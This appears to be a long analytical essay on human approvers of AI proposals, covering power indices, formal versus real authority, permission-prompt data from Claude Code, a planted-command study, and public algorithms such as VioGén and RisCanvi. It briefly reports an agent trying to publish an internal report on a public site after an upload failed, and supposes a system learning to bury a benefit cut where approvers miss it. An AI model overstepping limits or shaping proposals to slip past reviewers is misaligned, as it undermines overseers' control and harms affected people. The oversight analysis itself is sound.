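Sociologists and political scientists have a different way of measuring a veto, which ignores people's preferences. *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), better known in its 1971 version, distinguishes the power to prevent an action from the power to initiate one. *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech, 2002) gives the formulas and defends them against the common view that they add nothing to other measures of voting power.

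The method counts every possible combination of votes once. It assumes only that each person is free to vote either way, not that people vote at random. If a proposer and an approver must both agree, there are four combinations, and only the one with two yes votes leads to action. A party's power to prevent action is the share of combinations leading to action that it could block by changing its own vote. Either party could block the only such combination here, so each scores 1, the maximum.

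A party's power to initiate is the share of losing vote combinations that it could turn into winning ones by changing its own vote. Three combinations lose: only the proposer votes yes, only the approver does, or neither does. The approver can change the result only when the proposer alone voted yes, so she scores 1/3. By the same reasoning, the proposer also scores 1/3.

Someone who decides alone scores 1 for both the power to initiate and the power to prevent. If either of two people can act alone, as when anybody may raise a fire alarm, each scores 1 for the power to initiate but only 1/3 for the power to prevent. If a third party is added and all three must consent, everybody keeps a full power to prevent, but the power to initiate falls to 1/7. Adding a second human approver to an AI system would therefore leave the first one's veto intact and make it harder for anyone to get anything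 done. Leech gives the example of the United States, which can block certain major decisions of the International Monetary Fund but has much less power to initiate them.

The measures distinguish the power to stop something from the power to bring it about. But they give the proposer and the approver identical scores, and those scores are the same whether the fallback is 0, 20 or 45, even though the results on the line were 100, 80 and 55. The word "initiate" is also misleading, because in Coleman's sense a party initiates an action by adding the vote that a proposal lacks, whoever drafted it. Leech explains that Coleman had in mind decisions such as passing a law, whose consequences for each member are already settled when the vote takes place. In the final-offer model, the proposer gains its advantage before the vote, by choosing what to propose.

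Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argued in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that no power index, however sophisticated, can take account of where the power to set the agenda lies. The objection is right about proposers and approvers, but it applies less to Coleman than to people who use his numbers carelessly. He claimed to measure the power that formal rules confer, and he warned that this measure by itself gave no basis for predicting behaviour.

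### When the approver does not know what she is approving

Unlike the approver on the line from 0 to 100, few real approvers can see exactly where each offer lies. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, examine what happens to someone who has the right to decide but lacks information. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors, but the company's top executives may sway the board. Those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

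"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations", by Aghion and Tirole, models a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and some are so bad that nobody would choose one blindly. Both investigate, and each learns either everything or nothing. If the boss learns the facts, she picks her own favourite project. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite. She accepts because his project is on average good for her and she might pick a worse one herself, so he has real authority without formal authority.

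If the boss informs herself with probability *E* and the subordinate is informed with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. Suppose, for illustration, that a human approver informs herself in 5 per cent of cases and an AI proposer is informed in 90 per cent. The proposer then has real authority in 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, of cases. The approver decides for herself in 5 per cent, and in the remaining 9.5 per cent neither is informed and nothing happens.

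Even this overstates the power of someone who can only say yes or no, because Aghion and Tirole's boss can replace the subordinate's project with her own. In the version of the model where the boss and subordinate can verify each other's facts, Aghion and Tirole assume that each party's favourite project leaves the other better off than no project at all. An approver with only a veto would therefore accept the proposer's favourite even in the 5 per cent of cases where she knew of a better one. The proposer would get its way whenever it was informed, in 90 per cent of cases. Information alone would gain her nothing, because she could use it only to reject the project, which would leave her worse off.

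An approver may lose little when someone else holds the real authority. In the model, her loss depends on congruence, the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. With the illustrative percentages, a boss who can choose her own project gets about 82 per cent of her best profit when congruence is 0.9, before subtracting the cost of her own checking. She gets about 31 per cent when congruence is 0.3, although her signature is equally uninformed in both cases.

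Congruence also affects how much the boss checks. Her gain from becoming informed is 1 − *αe* of her best profit, where *α* is the congruence and *e* is the probability that her subordinate is informed. If *e* is 0.9, the gain is 0.73 of her best profit when congruence is 0.3, but only 0.19 when it is 0.9. A sensible boss therefore checks less as she comes to trust her subordinate. Rubber-stamping is then a reasonable response to a good record, provided she has judged the congruence correctly, and urging approvers to check more carefully would not change the incentive. If an organisation updates an AI system or gives it new instructions, an approver who relies on its old record may check far too little and have no way of noticing.

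Aghion and Tirole identify other conditions that shift real authority towards the subordinate. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each. Under time pressure, she investigates only briefly, and if her interests align closely enough with the subordinate's, she approves without checking at all. They mention external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only after receiving it. Many people who approve AI output are in that position by design, since they first hear of a matter when the finished proposal appears on the screen.

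An uninformed approver can sometimes use a veto to get information. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one of the serious projects would cause the boss a loss. She can then refuse everything until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project. The evidence must be what they call hard information, which she can verify immediately and without effort. For example, a scientist could refuse to let an agent submit a computing job until it had produced a test run whose output she could inspect. A fluent explanation from the agent would not be enough unless she could check it.

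### Proposals that nobody makes

So far the approver has had a proposal in front of her. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, argued that students of local politics had missed half of how power works by looking only at decisions people made. They used "nondecision-making" to mean limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. People who succeed in this do not need to win votes, because the question that would threaten them never comes up.

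A person who can approve or refuse decisions may still have no power over which matters are considered. Suppose an agency's AI system searches for claimants who have received too much money and sends each case to an official, who must approve the demand for repayment. She may refuse every unfair demand, but she will never see a claimant who received too little, because nobody configured the system to look for one. A record of her decisions would show an active and independent approver but would not include the underpaid claimants. Arnstein's poor mothers were in a similar position when they asked interviewers for playgrounds without knowing that free health insurance was an option. In Philadelphia, by contrast, residents had the right to initiate plans, so they could raise matters that the city had left out.

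The idea of nondecisions is difficult to apply because there is no end to the things that nobody proposes. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, thought that Bachrach and Baratz had pointed to a possible area of neglect without providing a useful tool for studying it. He complained that they did not separate issues that somebody covertly suppresses from those that a general bias in the system keeps out. The distinction matters for assigning blame, because an agency that tells its contractor to ignore underpayments has done something different from one that never thought of them. The result is the same for the underpaid claimant, however, and the remedy in both cases is to let someone other than the proposer add cases to the queue.

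### A veto that nobody uses

An approver's power can also show in what is never proposed. Bachrach and Baratz take the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only bills that a majority will accept, Congress may pass all of them. That wouldn't show that the president has power over Congress, because its members' right to refuse had already influenced which bills he sent.

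The final-offer model has the same feature. The approver accepts the offer in all three rows of the table, so her refusal rate is zero. Her veto still lowers the result from 100 to 55 when her fallback is 45, but it has no effect when her fallback is 0. An approver who never refuses may therefore have a strong veto, a weak one or none.

Some unused vetoes are weak, however. Bachrach and Baratz set out conditions under which a threat gives one person power over another, and several apply to the approver. The proposer must know what she expects of it, regard a refusal as a loss, and believe that she would go through with it. For example, a famous general may defy a president if he thinks the president lacks the will or the popular support to act against him. Bachrach and Baratz add that repeated threats lose their credibility if nobody carries them out. If an approver objects to a hundred drafts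 and then signs them all, the proposer learns that it can ignore her objections.

An unused veto is working if the proposer would have offered something different without it. For presidents and parliaments, this is mostly guesswork. With an AI system, an organisation could run the same cases in a test environment, telling the system in one set of runs that a person will review its proposals and in the other that they will take effect directly. If the proposals do not differ, the prospect of a reviewer's refusal is not shaping what the system drafts, though it may still affect the choices of the people who configured the system.

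### An AI system as the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal wrote about officials, and Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model he built with Romer puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. To predict anything with it, one must first specify what both sides want, what the rules are, whether the voters look ahead and who knows what. Several of these change when an AI system drafts the proposals.

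Everybody could guess that the school superintendent always wanted a larger budget, so voters could discount what he told them. An AI system may have no fixed goal of its own. Its proposals may lean one way on Monday's cases and another way on Tuesday's because of differences in wording that the approver cannot see. Where they lean consistently, the cause may be the organisation that configured the system, for instance by instructing it to keep costs down, or training that nobody intended to have that effect. An approver who does not know which outcome the proposer favours cannot correct for it.

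This can also work in her favour. If an organisation builds a system to serve the approver, the system's aim may be close to 50, and it will then propose something close to 50 whatever the fallback. A scientist who configures her own agent can hope for this. An official who reviews drafts from a system her agency bought has less reason to hope for it, and the claimant has even less, because the official and the agency may not want what the claimant wants. In both cases, the relevant aim is that of the people who chose the system's instructions. The model applies even if the machine has no intentions, as long as some process selects, from the proposals the approver will accept, the one that best fits somebody else's target.

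Romer and Rosenthal assume, for simplicity, that the proposer knows what the voters want. This is a demanding assumption for a school board facing thousands of voters. It may be closer to the truth for an AI system facing a single approver, especially if the system can use a log of everything she has accepted and refused. A small change to the example shows how this knowledge affects the outcome. Suppose the fallback is 20 and the proposer thinks the approver is equally likely to want 40 or 50. If she wants 40, she accepts nothing above 60. If she wants 50, she accepts up to 80. An offer of 80 has an even chance of passing and otherwise leaves 20, so it yields 50 on average, while an offer of 60 is certain to pass. A proposer that wants the highest average result therefore offers 60. If the approver wants 50, she ends up 10 points from it. A proposer that knew this would have offered 80 and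 left her 30 points away, so the proposer's uncertainty gave her some protection.

Good prediction can also help the approver, because it makes anticipated reactions possible. A proposer that knows what she will refuse can avoid proposing it. The danger is greater when the proposer predicts what she will notice rather than what she would want if she understood the matter. She might refuse a benefit cut in the first line of a draft but approve the same cut in an appendix. If developers tune a system to obtain approvals, it could learn to put the cut in the appendix even though nobody planned that.

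In the referendums, the law generally set the fallback, so the proposer could not control it. An AI agent can change the fallback as it works. Suppose an agent in PegasusAI Studio asks a scientist to approve submitting a workflow after it has already rewritten her input files, which by default it may do without asking. If she refuses, she has no results, and her files stay altered unless she kept a copy of the originals. Each unapproved step may be harmless in itself and still leave her worse off if she refuses the next request. A platform that can restore the earlier state at any point would protect her veto better than one that only asks her more often.

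Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote, but an AI system can produce another draft in seconds, so an approver who refuses 80 may get a better offer instead of the fallback. That is roughly what happened in Philadelphia in 1967, when the city was short of time and had to make the residents a different offer. If reviewing new drafts took no time or effort, the approver could hold out for 50. But reading them takes time and tires her, while the system can keep producing more, so after the sixth draft she may settle for something she would have rejected at first.

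Repeated proposals can weaken a group of approvers even more. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who can keep making proposals to a voting body, with each accepted proposal becoming the new status quo. In a wide range of settings, including dividing a sum of money, the proposer gets her favourite outcome wherever the process starts, even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to later proposals. This result applies to groups because a different majority may favour each step. A single approver with settled preferences can refuse any step away from what they want. Replacing one approver with a committee that decides by majority may therefore make the proposer stronger.

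A single approver who faces the same proposer many times can also use refusals to get better offers. At a fallback of 20, an offer of 80 is no better for her than a refusal, so she loses nothing by refusing it, and she loses only one point by refusing 79. If she turns down all such offers, a proposer that learns from refusals will have to come closer to 50. But this works only if somebody passes the refusals on to the system or to the people who configure it. Otherwise, an official who has sent back forty drafts for the same fault may find it again in the next one.

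## Do people who approve AI decisions refuse the bad ones?

An approver can use refusals to get better proposals only if she refuses the bad ones. Suppose two officials, Ruth and Carl, each review 1,000 proposals from an AI system, and 20 in each batch would harm somebody. Ruth refuses all 20 harmful proposals and ten harmless ones, while Carl refuses one harmful proposal and 29 harmless ones. Both have a refusal rate (the share of all proposals refused) of 3 per cent, but Ruth's catch rate (the share of bad proposals refused) is 100 per cent and Carl's is 5 per cent.

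Carl would have done almost as well by refusing 3 per cent of drafts at random, which would catch, on average, 3 per cent of the harmful ones. His record may still look conscientious, because it shows 30 refusals with a written reason for each. A catch rate also means little on its own, because an official who refused every draft would catch every harmful one.

The refusal rate limits the catch rate. If 100 of the 1,000 drafts were harmful, someone who refused only 30 could catch at most 30 per cent of them. But this helps only if someone knows how many proposals were bad, and usually nobody has counted. An organisation can plant bad proposals among the real ones or re-examine a sample of what the approver accepted. Re-examination is slow when harm is rare. Carl approved 970 drafts, of which 19 were harmful, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two harmful drafts, and roughly one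 such sample in eight would contain none. Re-examination also requires a second reviewer who can recognise what Carl missed.

### A planted command in Claude Code

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, each of which asks whether the agent may take a single action, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, careful users would also approve nearly all of them.

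Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

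The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Anthropic does not give the testers' refusal rate for ordinary prompts, which makes these figures harder to interpret. If they refused ordinary prompts as rarely as Claude Code's users do, they refused dangerous commands much more often than ordinary ones early in a session, but only slightly more often by the end.

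The test setting may have lowered the catch rate. A tester has none of her own files to lose, wants to finish the task, and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment can do much harm. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The setting is less likely to explain why the catch rate fell over the session, because the environment was just as artificial at the fifth prompt as at the fiftieth. However, Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. People who get through more than 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest, in which case differences between people, rather than tiredness, explain part of the fall.

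Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Of the 116 it let through, the testers had refused only six. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, so the human approver would have added almost nothing. That result depends on the kind of danger the study planted, though. Knowing the project doesn't help someone spot a command that any professional would recognise as dangerous, but it could help in real work, where an ordinary command may delete a folder that only its owner knows is irreplaceable.

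Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The company re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often such harm occurs in general.

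Research outside the company gives the finding some support. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Yan compared three arrangements: approving each action, leaving the review to a model, and writing rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The participants' rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than either other arrangement. Across the study, participants explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent proposed them.

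### Permissions granted in advance

A refusal rate covers only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had rules that allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. By a broader measure, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

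If users have already used these permissions to exempt the commands they consider routine, the remaining prompts should be for less familiar actions. Approving 97 per cent of those is more worrying than approving 97 per cent of all actions.

Standing permission can be a sensible use of an approver's power. Someone who permits an agent to run one test program makes that decision once instead of a hundred times. But a rule that allows anything written in Python also covers code the agent has not yet written.

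*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without prompts, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of them in a session. In 31, a prompt had appeared but did not make clear what the command would do to the files. (Some reports evidently belong to both groups.) Accident reports leave out the cases where a prompt prevented an accident, so these numbers cannot show whether prompts are worth having. But in most of the 105 cases, the agent had not asked for approval, so the problem was not a careless answer.

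Anthropic has now made automated approval the normal arrangement. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started with the automated check instead of prompts, unless the user or the team's administrator chose otherwise. The check remained optional for the time being for Enterprise customers and those who use the agent through cloud providers. In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that the same default would reach most of its Claude apps the following week. The agent can still ask the user for approval, and prompts return if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

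Under the default setting, the user approves less and observes more, and the company that supplies the agent also supplies the check on it. A user who approved every prompt without reading it loses little, because she had formal authority over the agent's actions but hardly any real authority. The loss is greater for a user who read the prompts, though she can turn them back on.

### Why users reject plans more often than steps

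The gap between Anthropic's figures for plans and prompts could arise even if people read both with the same care, because a plan gives them more to reject. Suppose a user objects to 3 per cent of an agent's steps, whether she sees them one at a time or in a plan. She then approves 97 per cent of single steps. If her objections are independent of one another, a plan of 16 steps will contain at least one step she objects to about 39 per cent of the time. The same standard would produce both of Anthropic's figures. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic does not report how long the plans were.

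A plan is also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what different products show their users. Plans and "diffs", which display the lines of a file that would change, give the most information. Most approval prompts in actual products show a raw command on a single line, which gives very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a short command that runs a file called setup.py. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code inside the file, which the prompt does not show.

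Plans also cover things users have opinions about. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65 per cent, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Slightly more than half stepped in over a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and about as many because the agent had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers can often spot the first three problems in a plan, while the last usually appears in a permission prompt. Fewer developers may have cited risky commands partly because agents rarely propose them, but the answers suggest that people supervise agents mainly to get the work they wanted.

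The consequences of refusing also depend on when it happens. Someone who rejects a plan at the start has lost only a few minutes and can say what she wants instead, so her refusal works much like a right to amend. Rejecting a command in the middle of a task may stop work that she is waiting for, and it can be unclear whether she has refused that one action or ruled out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that permission systems let users make this distinction. Without it, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another command with the same effect.

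Still, approving an agent's plan is no substitute for approving its steps. Experienced developers tend to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research cited in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). But agents also take steps that weren't in the plan. Inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when that failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked it. A user could have read the original plan carefully and had no reason to refuse it, because the dangerous step was a response to an unforeseen error.

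### Tired approvers and deferential ones

An approver may miss a bad proposal because she has stopped reading closely, or she may read it closely and accept it because the machine suggested it. Mitchell and colleagues discuss both problems in a position paper that reviews earlier research. "Approval fatigue" is the loss of attention that comes from answering one prompt after another, and it would explain a fall in the catch rate during a session. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related effect, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

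Rest and fewer prompts should help a tired approver but would do little for one who defers to the machine. If the problem is anchoring, the natural remedy is to have the approver record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a slower loss of skill that neither remedy addresses. People who leave a task to a machine get less practice at it and may eventually become unable to recognise a bad result. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better the machine performs, the less prepared its operator is for its failures.

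Warning people about the danger may not be enough, as a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues doesn't support the idea that awareness makes approvers careful. They asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review, from reading files that contain passwords to running destructive commands. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often did so for at least one type, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such knowledge. The difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure somebody also reported more approval without close review than others did, for six of the seven types. The answers are self-reported, however, and developers who know about security problems may simply be more candid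 about their lapses.

Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving their agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. A developer can therefore review finished code carefully but approve the commands that produced it without close review, and some of those commands leave no trace in the code.

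Lack of time can prevent people from checking every AI decision properly, even when they intend to. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops where people from computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about selective approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades or looking for points the AI tended to award wrongly. The workshops recorded how people experienced the task, so they do not establish that the selective approaches caught more errors.

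Faas and colleagues use an account by Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise when she should, be in control of herself (not exhausted, for instance), and want to do the job properly. A right to refuse gives her at most the ability to intervene. A claimant whose benefit depends on an official's approval needs that official to meet the other three conditions as well.

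### Officials who could change the result

Public agencies' best-known records of how often officials depart from an algorithm predate the current generation of AI. The tools were fairly simple scoring systems. Officials could change the results themselves, not just veto them, but they seldom did.

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used a questionnaire and a hidden formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Caseworkers made the final choice but changed the computer's profile in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. They had to justify their choice only if they changed the profile, so agreeing was always less work.

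Despite the low rate, many job centres were dissatisfied with profiling. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called it useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The rate also left out some of the staff's influence. Caseworkers entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions, and some adjusted them to get the profile they thought right. The record would show each of these cases as an acceptance, although the caseworker had overruled the machine. Nobody could review these decisions, and they depended on the caseworker's goodwill towards the jobseeker.

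Nobody can calculate a catch rate for the Polish system, because nobody had established what a correct profile was. The labour ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60 per cent of unemployed people in the middle profile and 20 per cent in each of the other two, rather than basing the profiles on a statistical analysis of people's needs. It later changed these targets. A caseworker who considered one person at a time would have had no way to see or refuse the ministry's choice of targets.

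Spain's VioGén, which the interior ministry launched in 2007, scores the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Police officers ask her a series of questions, and the software turns the answers into a risk level with protective measures attached. Officers are regularly reported to keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure is older than it often appears. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traced it to a 2014 study. It appears again in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a report on an external audit that Eticas began in 2021 after the ministry had not taken up its offer of an internal one. Officials gave The New York Times roughly the same figure for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but it is unclear whether they had made a new count.

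The New York Times also reported that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after VioGén had assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of those killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) gives this as 55 of 247, which reduces the proportion from 56 to 22 per cent. The newspaper's version is more reliable, since the review covered only 98 cases.

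Even 55 of 98 doesn't measure how many errors the police missed, because a low score can be a correct estimate and still precede a killing. To calculate the officers' catch rate, we would need to know how many scores were too low when the software produced them, and how many of those an officer then raised. The public figures don't include this. By the same reasoning as in Ruth and Carl's example, if one score in ten were too low, officers who changed one in twenty could have corrected at most half of the errors, and only if every change was right.

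Sanz Gallardo attributes the officers' agreement to anchoring, heavy workloads and the need for standard procedures. The score also leads directly to a set of police measures, so an officer who disagrees has to depart from a procedure already under way. The women could have pointed out some of the mistakes, but Eticas found that only 35 per cent knew their score.

In January 2025, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the system after questions about its effectiveness, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Sanz Gallardo describes the resulting system, VioGén 2, which has no "no risk" category and requires officers to record qualitative information about the woman's circumstances as well as the standard answers. Each woman is also supposed to receive a personal protection plan. These changes address what officers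 know and what they can do, which is more promising than reminding them again that they may overrule the score. But Sanz Gallardo's article, written after the reform, still uses the old 95 per cent figure, so it is still unclear whether officers now correct more scores.

In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and the estimate can affect parole. Professionals make the final decision, but their evaluation seems to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Staff interview the inmates and enter the risk factors themselves, so both judgements draw on the same interview and will often agree even if neither influences the other.

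Whether this agreement is a problem depends on how good the tool is, and the audits disagree. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* concluded from interviews and public data that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair, and that the professionals who used it often did not fully understand how it worked. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*, the Catalan justice department said that an external audit it commissioned in 2023 had found the tool's predictive capacity "robust" and comparable to that of similar instruments abroad. Neither account settles the matter, because Eticas worked from outside the system and the department was defending its own tool.

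*A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) asked members of the public, students and professionals to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime within two years. Their predictions were more accurate when they had help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. This complicates the case against deference, because if a tool predicts better than the people using it, an official who overrules it more often may make more mistakes. The official's independent judgment helps the inmate only when the official knows something the tool has missed.

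### Reviewers who do correct the machine

People do correct AI systems in some settings, usually when they have something to inspect besides the request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the most serious types of action without close review: reading secrets, using protected data, changing the configuration of live systems, and running destructive or privileged commands. A diff gives the developer a specific change to compare with what she asked for. The evidence is modest, since only six of the 76 connections that the researchers tested between review practices and types of action were statistically significant. One of the six was in the opposite direction, as developers who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secrets without close review.

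Developers also reject finished work. Many coding agents submit their changes as a "pull request", a package that somebody must accept before it is merged into the project. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier study of 600 agent pull requests that reviewers rejected, some because the agent strayed from what was wanted or added features nobody asked for. These reviewers could see the complete change, and no agent was waiting mid-task for their answer. Yet the format does not guarantee a thorough review. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which pull requests written with AI were merged faster, and with fewer recorded comments, than those written by people alone.

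People also correct AI agents without being asked for approval. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, which found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, instead of answering prompts. More than half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey supervised agents in this way. People who do so could refuse almost nothing at the prompts and still stop a good deal of bad work. However, an interruption comes too late to stop an irreversible action that takes only a second.

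The caseload also differs. A developer may read one plan at the start of a task but face dozens of prompts before it is finished, and the participants who graded tests preferred to spend their few minutes on the answers most likely to contain an error. A supervisor could likewise send an official 50 doubtful cases, each with its full file, instead of 1,000 drafts. The official would have more time for each decision, but the share of harmful drafts she catches would also depend on whoever selects the cases. If the selection leaves out half of the harmful drafts, she cannot catch more than half of them.

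Doctors readily refuse AI advice, but their record shows that frequent refusal isn't necessarily a success. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review of research, reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate diagnostic suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. They also accept wrong suggestions that fit what they already believed. Forming a view first should keep an approver from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it may leave her anchored on her own. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis will probably notice when the AI system disagrees, but refusing its suggestion helps the patient only if she correctly works out which diagnosis is wrong.

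## Whose power is it when an official, an employee or a user approves?

An official who refuses all harmful drafts protects the people they would have hurt, but she gives those people no power. They did not choose her, and her agency can replace her with someone less careful. Arnstein's ladder is about the power of the have-nots, whereas most people who approve AI decisions are officials, employees or customers. An approver can therefore have plenty of control over a decision while the people affected by it have none.

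To find out whose power an approval is, it helps to ask who appointed the approver, who can dismiss her, whom she answers to and who bears the result of a mistake. The details differ between countries and employers, but the usual answers are these:

| Approver | Who appoints her | Who can dismiss her | Whom she answers to | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official signing off a benefit decision | The agency | The agency | Her superiors and, through them, elected politicians | The claimant |
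| Employee clearing a queue | The employer | The employer | A manager | Customers or other outsiders, and the employee if her employer blames her |
| User permitting an agent's action | Herself, by choosing the product | Nobody, though the provider can change what needs her approval | Herself, or her employer if she is at work | The user and anyone else the action affects |
| Panel drawn from the affected public | The organisation that convenes it, or the public by election | Usually whoever appointed it | The convenor or a constituency | The panel's members and people like them |

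The affected public appoints the approver in only one row, and only if it elects the panel. The user comes closest to governing herself, because she bears much of the result of what she approves.

### Moynihan, Walinsky and the official's mandate

The official has some claim to be using the citizens' own power. Voters elect a government, the government appoints the head of the agency, and the agency authorises the official to sign. Voters who dislike how the agency treats claimants can elect a different government, which can change the agency's rules or staff. According to Arnstein, Moynihan argued only that city councils represent the community, but the same reasoning extends to the official.

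Arnstein's own evidence partly supports this argument, since many of the citizens' groups in the HUD study did not represent their whole neighbourhood. An elected council has at least faced everyone who chose to vote. It also has to consider people a neighbourhood group can leave out, such as taxpayers elsewhere or claimants in the next district.

Walinsky replied in a review of Moynihan's book *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding*. Bedford-Stuyvesant had as many people as Cincinnati but only one high school. Its infant mortality rate was twice the national average, and it had more than 8,000 abandoned buildings. He asked in what sense elected representatives had spoken for such a place. Its 450,000 residents were less than 6 per cent of New York's eight million, so even if all of them had agreed, a candidate for citywide office could have won without them.

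A group can have the vote and still have nobody in office who depends on its support. The bad schools and empty buildings Walinsky cites can have many causes besides poor representation. The lack of urban renewal money is ambiguous too, because that programme displaced so many poor Black residents that, as Arnstein notes, people called its plans "Negro removal plans". The lawsuit over the district's first congressman is stronger evidence because it concerns representation itself.

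Arnstein sided with Walinsky, but she did not reject elections. In cities likely to become predominantly Black, she expected groups such as Philadelphia's Area Wide Council to aim for "a black city hall, achieved by the elective process". She expected demands for separate neighbourhood governments in cities that would stay mostly white. On her view, the power behind an elected official's approval can belong to the have-nots if they have enough votes to replace the official.

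Benefit claimants can rarely use their votes to change how an official decides their claims. They are usually a minority, they live all over the country, and each has one vote to judge a government's whole record. The people a faulty system wrongly refuses are an even smaller group, and many may not know that it has happened to others. Moynihan's argument can justify the official's right to decide their claims, but it does not give them a way to make her decide differently.

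### Rules that Gemini drafts and officials sign

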